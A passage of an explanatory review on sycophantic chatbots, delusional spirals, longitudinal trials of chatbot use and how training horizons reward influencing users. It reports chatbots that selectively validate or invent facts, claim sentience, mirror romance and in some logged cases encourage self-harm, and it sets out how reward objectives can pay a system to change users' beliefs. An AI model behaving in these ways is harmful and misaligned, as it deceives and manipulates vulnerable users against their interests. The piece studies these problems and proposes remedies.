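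When Brooks voiced doubts, however, his chatbot defended the theory instead of agreeing with him. A model closer to his case would have the bot validate what the user hopes is true, whatever they say in a particular message. Such a bot would always push in the same direction, and even a user who began as a sceptic could end up deluded.

The model also leaves out evidence from outside the chat. Suppose the user sees impartial facts elsewhere, each as informative as one of the bot's reports. If the user is nearly sure of the false answer, it would take five outside facts per message to cancel the average push from a bot that always validates and may invent facts. Against the truthful bot with two facts to choose from, 1.4 would be enough. A single piece of outside evidence can be much stronger than one of these facts, as Gemini's verdict was for Brooks. But people in a spiral may stop listening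 to anyone else. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how users can come to trust the bot over external sources, or to see mainstream knowledge as irrelevant compared with the private understanding they have built with it.

The model probably makes the spiral too fast because it treats every report as new evidence. A real user may notice that the tenth message repeats the third, and would then need twelve distinct points to reach 99 per cent. The model also allows only two answers, so it cannot represent a belief that is partly right or a better explanation that the user had not considered.

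Nobody knows what value of π would represent a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50 to 70 per cent, based on a 2025 study of several models. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same study for a sycophancy rate of 58.2 per cent, but report that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither rate measures how often a chatbot selects facts to suit its user over a long conversation.

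Chandra and colleagues argue that people could resist the chatbot's influence no better than an ideal reasoner could. This is plausible for someone who makes the same false assumption as the model's user and reasons less carefully from it, but it is not a strict limit. People who barely change their minds whatever a chatbot tells them are poor Bayesians, yet they would be safer than the model's user.

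Finally, the model covers only beliefs. It leaves out the hours people spend with the chatbot and their withdrawal from friends, which Chandra and colleagues list as gaps, and it holds the user's preferences fixed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate clinical category, uses the term "AI-associated" because a causal link has not yet been established. The essay *A Simple Model of AI “Psychosis”* puts more weight on the user's own risk factors for mania. Its explanation does not require AI systems to push people into such states deliberately.

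### Rival models of the feedback

Batista and Griffiths also treat sycophancy as biased selection, but their bot is milder. It produces examples as though the user's stated hypothesis were true, so some still count against it. With the same probabilities as before, a user who is 90 per cent sure of the false answer would hear it supported 58 per cent of the time. Because that is exactly how often the user expects to hear it, the average belief across many users never changes, yet each user becomes more and more confident in one hypothesis. As a group, the users learn nothing from the bot.

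The two models predict very different outcomes for unlikely beliefs. In Batista and Griffiths's model, if users start out 10 per cent confident in a false answer, about 10 per cent of them eventually become sure of it. In Chandra and colleagues' model with π = 1, fewer than one in a thousand do, because the bot quickly confirms their initial scepticism. Batista and Griffiths also tested their idea on 557 people working on a number puzzle. An ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

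Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a quantity that changes continuously. With L for the log-odds of the delusional view, the simplest version of their equation is

dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh(L)

Here a, the strength of the feedback, is how much the bot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The second term, where r is the user's own rate of reconsidering, pulls belief back towards indecision. If a is below 2r, this pull outweighs the feedback and extreme beliefs fade. If a is above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and the user settles into one of two firm beliefs. Strong enough genuine outside evidence can dislodge a delusional belief. A bot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to counter, because its evidence follows the user's belief and so adds to the feedback.

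Chandra and colleagues' rules imply a similar threshold. Once a user is nearly certain of the false answer, a bot that may invent facts sends more confirming than contradicting reports only if π is above about 0.17. For the truthful bot with two facts, the threshold is about 0.42. Below these values the user tends to drift back towards the truth, so some of the catastrophic spirals in the simulations would have been temporary. Ghosh and colleagues have not estimated a or r from real users, so we cannot use their model to determine whether a particular chatbot exceeds its threshold.

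In both of these models the bot's sycophancy is fixed. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an extension by Gallacher in which it rises as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. Two other papers look for this two-way influence in conversations. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations between GPT-4o-mini and another program playing the user, in which paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted a statistical model to real chat logs, in which 15.3 per cent of human messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion. A version with influence in both directions fitted significantly better than one without influence from chatbot to human. This supports the idea of a loop, but a better fit to observed conversations does not prove that the chatbot caused the beliefs.

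### Feedback across many users

Users also talk to other people, so Konigsberg added a second conversation to the model, in which the user spends ten rounds telling a listener what they believe. After a trusting user had talked to a fully sycophantic bot, the listener's confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower on average than if the bot had been impartial. Restricting the bot to true facts reduced this to 1.6 points. Informing the user hardly helped the listener. At π = 0.8, listeners lost 9.4 points after hearing from informed users and 9.8 after hearing from trusting ones.

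The use of averages explains the similarity better than Konigsberg's account, in which informed users sound moderate and so listeners do not notice the bias. Listeners in the model take every report at face value, however the speaker sounds. With a highly sycophantic bot, trusting users split between certainty in the truth and certainty in the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50 per cent, so the two groups have nearly the same average belief. Informed users mainly fail to pass on knowledge that an impartial bot would have given them.

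*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models users who each talk to a chatbot and also influence their neighbours in a social network. In the model, a small number of well-connected people who learn the truth can bring the whole network out of a false belief. This is encouraging, but the model makes it easy by assuming that these people ignore social pressure and that their confidence in the truth grows without limit.

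Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a slower loop that runs through training. A single model learns from the beliefs of all its users, and they learn from it in turn. Each user also gathers fresh evidence of their own at every step, which the model of Chandra and colleagues does not allow. The trouble is double counting. Users treat the model as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own opinion coming back. With N − 1 users, λ₁ for the weight that the model gives each user's belief and λ₂ for the weight that each user gives the model's, the group fails to settle on the truth if

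(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. In simulations with the left-hand side at 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth, while at 1.1 every run converged on a false value. The model includes no flattery, so removing sycophancy would not prevent the lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition is harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. Fact-checking also makes lock-in less likely, as do abilities that models gain independently of human opinion. In real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after some new GPT versions came out. In other cases variety increased, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models.

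## What happens to people over weeks of use

The models of delusional spirals use an assumed rule for how people respond to a chatbot. To find out how people actually respond, researchers have to follow them across sessions, and several groups have now done so for periods between two weeks and a year. The most informative study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user.

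### A trial with five doses

A relationship-seeking chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues define it, jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived experience and reveals more about itself over time. They controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to make some kind of behaviour more likely:

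new activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose. The researchers trained v on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, so that adding v made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it is unmodified Llama-3.1-70B.

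A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the relationship-seeking scores of models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25, in a test that used slightly stronger doses than the trial did.

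The trial used five doses: λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Participants found the model most engaging at λ = 0.5 and liked the strongest dose less, which a trial with only a warm and a cold version would not have shown. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this scale. The median 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the dose that people liked best.

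The researchers also randomised the topic (the participant's emotional life or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. They rated it after each conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. About 91 per cent of those who began the conversations finished the study.

### Early ratings and later outcomes

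The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 | Fell 1.70 a week across all conditions, faster at higher λ |
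| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose 1.92 a week across all conditions, faster at higher λ |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

A developer who relied on ratings from the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking models nearly threefold. People gradually tired of these models and came to like the colder ones more than they had at first, but after twenty sessions they still found the relationship-seeking models more engaging.

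The ratings were a worse guide to wellbeing. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but the benefit faded over the weeks. After a month, their emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed from the other group's by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05). Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. The narrow interval for emotional health rules out all but very small benefits or harms on average, though a few people could still have fared much better or worse.

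Discussing emotions rather than policy made people like the chatbot 3.9 points more in the first session, but left them with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

The dose that people found most engaging, λ = 0.5, also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship. Training on short-term ratings could therefore unintentionally push models towards the behaviour that makes people most attached. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why newer models show more relationship-seeking behaviour. But the researchers set the behaviour themselves, so their trial does not show that training on ratings would produce it.

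### How much of the attachment accumulated

To measure separation distress, the researchers asked participants each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Distress rose in every condition, and each unit of λ added 0.61 points a week. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some of the 1.92-point weekly increase may therefore reflect the approaching end of the study rather than a steadily growing bond.

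A behavioural measure gives some support to the self-reports. At the end of the four-week trial, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Within the trial, goodbyes were most common at moderate doses, but the overall rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

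That separate study, with 1,506 people, also allows a rough test of whether repetition matters. After a month of conversations, relationship-seeking models had raised people's belief that AI systems are conscious by 4.9 points more than relationship-avoiding models had. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. For the intention to seek AI companionship, the difference was 5.8 points after a month and 1.3 after one conversation. This is some of the most direct evidence that many conversations can change people in ways that one does not. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and those who had one conversation answered these questions about a month later, so an early effect could have faded by then.

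Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress changed over time. In 23 per cent of participants, distress rose as liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. Relationship-seeking models produced one extra case for every 23 people, a difference of about four percentage points. This implies that roughly a fifth of the people with relationship-avoiding models also fitted the profile.

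None of this is manipulation as defined earlier, because the chatbot gained no reward from attachment and the trial found no average harm to health from the relationship-seeking models. Someone may also want a warm chatbot and miss it afterwards without having been manipulated. It is more worrying that people felt less understood each week while their distress at parting grew, since one would expect both to rise in a deepening friendship. The trial also cannot separate warmth from flattery, because the steered model's sycophancy score in a benchmark test rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5.

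### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated flattery more directly. They made three versions of GPT-4o: one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. They tested what people choose after a short trial and what happens to people who keep using each version.

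To choose between the versions, 500 people had a three-turn conversation about a personal situation with each one, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic version. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

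In the longer test, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve sessions over three weeks about situations in which easy validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version again did well on immediate ratings, with its users finding the conversations more helpful and feeling better after them than users of the neutral version. They also felt increasingly understood, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

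Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for personal advice, with a gap between the two that was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

These results are the closest match to the contrast between short-term preference and long-term effect, because both were measured for the same chatbots. Both differences are modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic version had no significant effect on three of the four primary outcomes (intellectual humility, how favourably people saw themselves, and how understood they felt by other people), and its users did not spend less time with others. A developer choosing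 by immediate preference would have picked the sycophantic version, which appeared to make people's social lives slightly worse and showed no lasting benefit on these measures.

The two trials had conflicting results on whether people feel more or less understood as the weeks pass. This may be because they tested different behaviours, affirming someone's views in one and claiming a bond with them in the other, or because their questions differed in wording and timing.

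### Giving people a chatbot

Other studies track what changes when people start using a chatbot regularly. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people who used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations with 60 who used the internet and AI as usual. The first group was to have these conversations for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Their attachment to the chatbot rose by 33 percentage points, and their sense that it was empathetic rose by 26.

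The instructions probably account for some of this, since one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. Also, the comparison group rated AI in general, while the active users rated the chatbot they had been given. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI talked once a week to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Participants rated the chatbot further below their own companions in the second week than in the first, but from the third week the two sets of ratings converged on 16 of 22 measures. The researchers conclude that companionship can develop within a few conversations.

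The study's data also fit a simpler explanation, that participants brought expectations from their existing companions. After one conversation, they were not significantly less attached to the new chatbot than to their own companion. The study had no control group, and only 84 participants remained in the fourth week, so those who disliked the chatbot may have left.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no overall effect on social health or relationships. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. People who saw Replika as more human reported larger effects on their social lives, but the researchers did not randomise how human it seemed. A trial this small could easily miss effects of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

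Regular use can also do some good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, after six weeks users reported more positive emotion than the control group by a third of a standard deviation. Negative emotion did not change.

### Who becomes a heavy user

Heavy chatbot users tend to be worse off, but when people choose how much to use a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is the reason. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

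People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, 0.10 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and −0.05 for socialising on a scale from 0 to 5. But the researchers did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot, so people whose social lives were already getting worse might have used it more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the fall.

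The randomised parts of the trial gave mixed results. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, people spent longer with the voice versions, and the analysis adjusts for that difference, so it does not show the full effect of offering a voice. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, whereas in the steering-vector trial emotional conversations led to more reliance than political ones. These comparisons are not equivalent, because people can also bring up their feelings in an open-ended conversation.

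*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and then 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. However, the researchers measured in-person contact, wellbeing and later chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have come first and led people both to withdraw and to use the app more.

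Randomly assigning people to give up chatbots avoids this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

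Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they had asked family or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. If this explains the result, chatbot use can have a cumulative effect without any manipulation. Comparing replies could not detect that effect, because even an excellent answer about a recipe could do harm by replacing a conversation with another person.

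The evidence is still thin. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, while the control group received less than $6. Only 74 per cent of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout, but no adjustment can fully account for unknown reasons for leaving.

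### Logs from people who reported delusions

None of these trials involved use as intense as Allan Brooks's. Participants in the steering-vector trial each had at most about three and a half hours of conversation in total. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues spent about 13 hours with ChatGPT in four weeks, which is less than Brooks averaged in a day. Evidence about such extreme use comes mostly from the chat logs of people who say it harmed them.

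The most detailed analysis is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), led by Jared Moore, who had read parts of Brooks's chat for the New York Times. The team collected logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so much of the contact was spread over many sessions. The team wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did and had an AI model apply them to every message. The model's labels matched those of human coders moderately well, about as often as the human coders' labels matched each other.

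The coding model found signs of delusion in 15.5 per cent of users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. This does not show that romance kept people talking, since a deeply involved user might both write such messages and stay longer.

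Some of the failures were visible in single replies. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. A judge comparing two responses could have marked down the worst of these replies.

Researchers cannot estimate how common these spirals are from this sample, because the participants had reported harm, many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. The study has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm. Without one, researchers cannot tell which of the chatbot's behaviors are specific to spirals and which are typical of any long conversation.

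Larger collections have similar problems. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports of harm, and its raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of them. Some of the reports came from people describing what had happened to someone else. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives newer chatbots 677 stretches of real conversation from the logs of 18 people and examines how they reply. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals, but replaying an old conversation cannot show whether a better reply would have changed what the person came to believe.

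Figures for ordinary users are scarce and come mainly from AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate covers only attachment, not how many of these users hold false beliefs or whether ChatGPT contributed to those beliefs.

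## What a longer training horizon rewards

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, first-session ratings greatly overstated how much people would continue to prefer the warmer chatbots. One remedy is to lengthen the horizon by rewarding the policy for whole conversations, so that harm at turn sixty counts against the reply at turn forty-one. This helps if the harm lowers the later rewards. But if the conversation changes how the user judges replies, the later rewards may rise instead, and training will favour the replies that changed the user's judgement.

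### A judge who changes

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe this situation with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes. In a DR-MDP the rule can change, because it represents the judgement of a person who can change. The model has five parts:

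- **States**, written s. In a chat, the state is the conversation so far.
- **Actions**, written a. These are the possible replies.
- **Cognitive states**, written θ (theta). A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects how they evaluate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **Reward functions**, one for each cognitive state. R_θ(s, a) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a in state s.
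- **A transition rule**, which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.

A reply can therefore change both the conversation and the person who will judge the next reply. People can also judge situations in which their own thinking would be different. For example, someone can say today that they would not want a chatbot to feed a delusion they might develop next month.

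Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. The definition covers good and bad influence, including side effects.

### Influence that pays from the third step

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

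| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob scores each step as he is at that step, and that training maximises the total over H steps. The two main options are worth

never showing them: 10H

always showing them: −100 + 100(H − 1)

Doing nothing yields a higher total reward than the conspiracy theories over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). The conspiracy theories yield more over three steps (100 against 30) and over twenty (1,800 against 200). Developers often discount later rewards, but a mild discount would not change the result. Over an unlimited horizon, the conspiracy theories yield more whenever each step counts for more than 55 per cent of the step before it.

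Ordinary Bob would reject this plan at every step. He does not want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, so by his judgement each one subtracts another 100 from the total.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, concluding that the plan leaves Bob better off overall assumes that the scores of two different selves are on the same scale and that it makes sense to add them up. They also give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would accept the nudges and reject the conspiracy theories, but any formula that uses only the scores gives the same result for both cases.

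Adding up scores can even favor an action that every self opposes. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the altered self scores inaction 25 and influence 20, so both prefer inaction. Yet over two steps, influencing the person and then stopping earns 0 + 25, compared with 5 + 5 for doing nothing, because the altered self gives higher scores for everything. A chatbot that made its users more generous raters would benefit in the same way, even if they still disliked how it did so.

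### Harm that pays only in the short run

A longer horizon helps in the paper's clickbait example, where a recommender system can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first, but it disappoints the user, who then values later recommendations less.

Suppose a hypothetical system earns a reward of 5 for showing news to a trusting user and 8 for showing clickbait, but only 1 for showing anything to a disillusioned user. Seeing clickbait once permanently disillusions a trusting user. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, while showing only news earns 50. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, with some success.

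The best ten-step plan in this illustration is nine items of news followed by clickbait, for a total of 53. The clickbait does not reduce the total because the disappointment it causes comes after the horizon ends. In Carroll and colleagues' own solution, the system also shows clickbait at the final step. A chatbot whose training episodes each cover one session would have the same problem, since any harm that appears in the next session would not affect its reward.

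### Three effects of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues explain these opposite results by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- **It makes more kinds of influence possible.** Training with a horizon of three steps cannot discover a form of influence that takes ten.
- **It can make influence worth its cost.** Influence often lowers the reward at first, as it does with Bob, and pays only if enough steps remain to recover the loss.
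- **It can bring long-term costs into view.** This is why the longer horizon rules out most of the clickbait.

All three can apply to the same behaviour. In one example from the paper's appendix, changing the person takes two steps, which lose 10 each. The next step earns 9, and the reward falls by one with each further step. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence is impossible with a one-step horizon and earns less than inaction with horizons of two to five steps. It earns more with horizons of six to fifteen steps, and less again from sixteen onwards. Extending the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the person that is absent at twenty.

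Training also rewards different kinds of influence at different horizon lengths. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to remove clickbait, but the longer horizon lets the system learn how to make its users addicted.

Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. It covers a simplified setting with a finite number of states and no chance events, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. The condition is that the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them. If each self scores its own steps, every optimal policy then changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the system loses reward only once by changing them, while the gain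 grows with every further step. For example, a gain of 1 point per step makes up for a one-time loss of 1,000 points after 1,000 steps.

The theorem does not cover Bob exactly, because he can return to his ordinary self, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem also does not imply that the influence is bad, since a tutor whose students come to enjoy harder problems could satisfy the condition. It describes the best possible policy, which real training may never find.

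### Whose judgement counts

The totals for Bob depended on letting him score each step as he was at the time. A developer could use a different judge:

| Judge of every step | Total reward | What the best policy does to ordinary Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Sum of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t) | Leaves him alone |
| The self at each moment | Sum of R_θ_t(s_t, a_t) | Converts him if the horizon is three steps or more |
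| The final self | Sum of R_θ_H(s_t, a_t) | Converts him at any horizon |
| The self that would have developed without the AI | Sum of R_θ(s_t, a_t), with θ as it would be under inaction | Leaves him alone |

Letting the final self judge the whole conversation is the riskiest of the four options, because if users rate a chat only at the end, their earlier objections are ignored. The final self may seem a natural judge, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But this choice rewards converting Bob even with a single step, because the converted Bob gives it 100 and the ordinary Bob would have given inaction only 10. A developer would get the same result by replacing ratings of single replies with one rating per conversation. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings among Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that the concern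 is realistic. Collecting a rating after every reply and adding them up would be closer to using the self at each moment.

Developers can also train a policy over long simulated conversations against a frozen reward model. Carroll and colleagues compare this to judging every reply by the user's initial preferences. In their example of Charlie's therapy chatbot, replies that support his unhealthy thought patterns keep earning rewards because he approved of those patterns at the start.

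They call the result *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he recovers, the policy draws him back in despite his objections, because the frozen reward model still gives a reward of 100 for doing so. Updating the reward model may not help, since a person kept in one state may ask to stay there.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences may still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate a poet's life. A system that serves this initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to regret it.

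Real reward models differ from Charlie's because they combine many people's judgements. Carroll and colleagues think this mixture could still create incentives for influence, and they see little reason to expect it to balance people's conflicting preferences correctly. Adding up the scores over a conversation also includes the value of each history, which comparisons of single replies do not determine.

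Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find faults in each. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every self the person could become would prefer it to inaction. For Bob, that leaves only inaction. They conclude that developers must either accept systems that do very little or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work and argue for the second course. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict at any one moment. They would judge influence by how preferences develop, for example whether the person endorses the change on reflection and whether it rests on accurate beliefs. Drawing on a review of psychology, they also question whether the initial self is a neutral starting point, because people partly form their preferences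 while answering questions about them. The proposal describes good influence more fully, but a developer would still have to turn that description into a reward.

### Removing the reward for changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) bases its method on the fourth judge in the table, the self that would have developed without the AI. The paper calls part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily do harm through it, as with political beliefs. The method removes the reward for changing a user's beliefs, so designers don't have to define which beliefs the user should have.

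An action can affect later rewards along several causal paths. Some run through the delicate state, as when a system changes Bob's beliefs and then earns more reward from his new tastes. A *path-specific objective* counts only the paths that do not. To calculate it, the developer estimates how the delicate state would have developed under some default behaviour and computes the rewards as though it had developed that way. If the default is to do nothing, the calculation treats Bob as if the system had not influenced him. Each conspiracy theory then reduces the total reward by 100, so influencing Bob is never worthwhile at any horizon.

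In the paper's simplest test, an agent fetches an ice cream. The short route earns a reward of 10 and the long route earns 1, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this second agent takes the short route, so it still responds to changes it did not set out to cause.

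Farquhar and colleagues then simulated a recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. The model of delusional spirals by Chandra and colleagues suggests that beliefs may be unstable in long private chats, because its bot misleads users even though it gains nothing from changing them.

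The method also requires someone to decide what counts as delicate, observe it at least partly, and predict how it would have developed without the system. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The method also removes the reward for beneficial change. If a student's beliefs were marked as delicate, a tutor trained this way would get no reward for later success that depended on having corrected a misconception.

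### The dispute over short horizons

A simpler option is to keep the horizon at one reply. A policy trained this way gets no credit for changing the user at turn ten in a way that raises its reward at turn forty, so training gives it no incentive to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier papers that recommend short horizons for this reason.

However, much of the influence described so far involves no investment. Flattery can earn a high rating immediately, and a policy that flatters at every turn can change someone a great deal without any planning. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that training on the next turn favours validation even when disagreement would serve the user better. It attributes this partly to commercial pressure, since companies can measure satisfaction and retention much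 more easily than long-term outcomes.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on the time a user would spend watching in that session. The system optimized only one recommendation at a time, but the prediction depended on what it would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system approaches the best long-horizon policy if a developer repeatedly deploys it and retrains its predictions on the new data, provided the predictions are accurate enough. A company that scored every chat reply by its predicted effect on whether users return next month would in effect be training with a one-month horizon.

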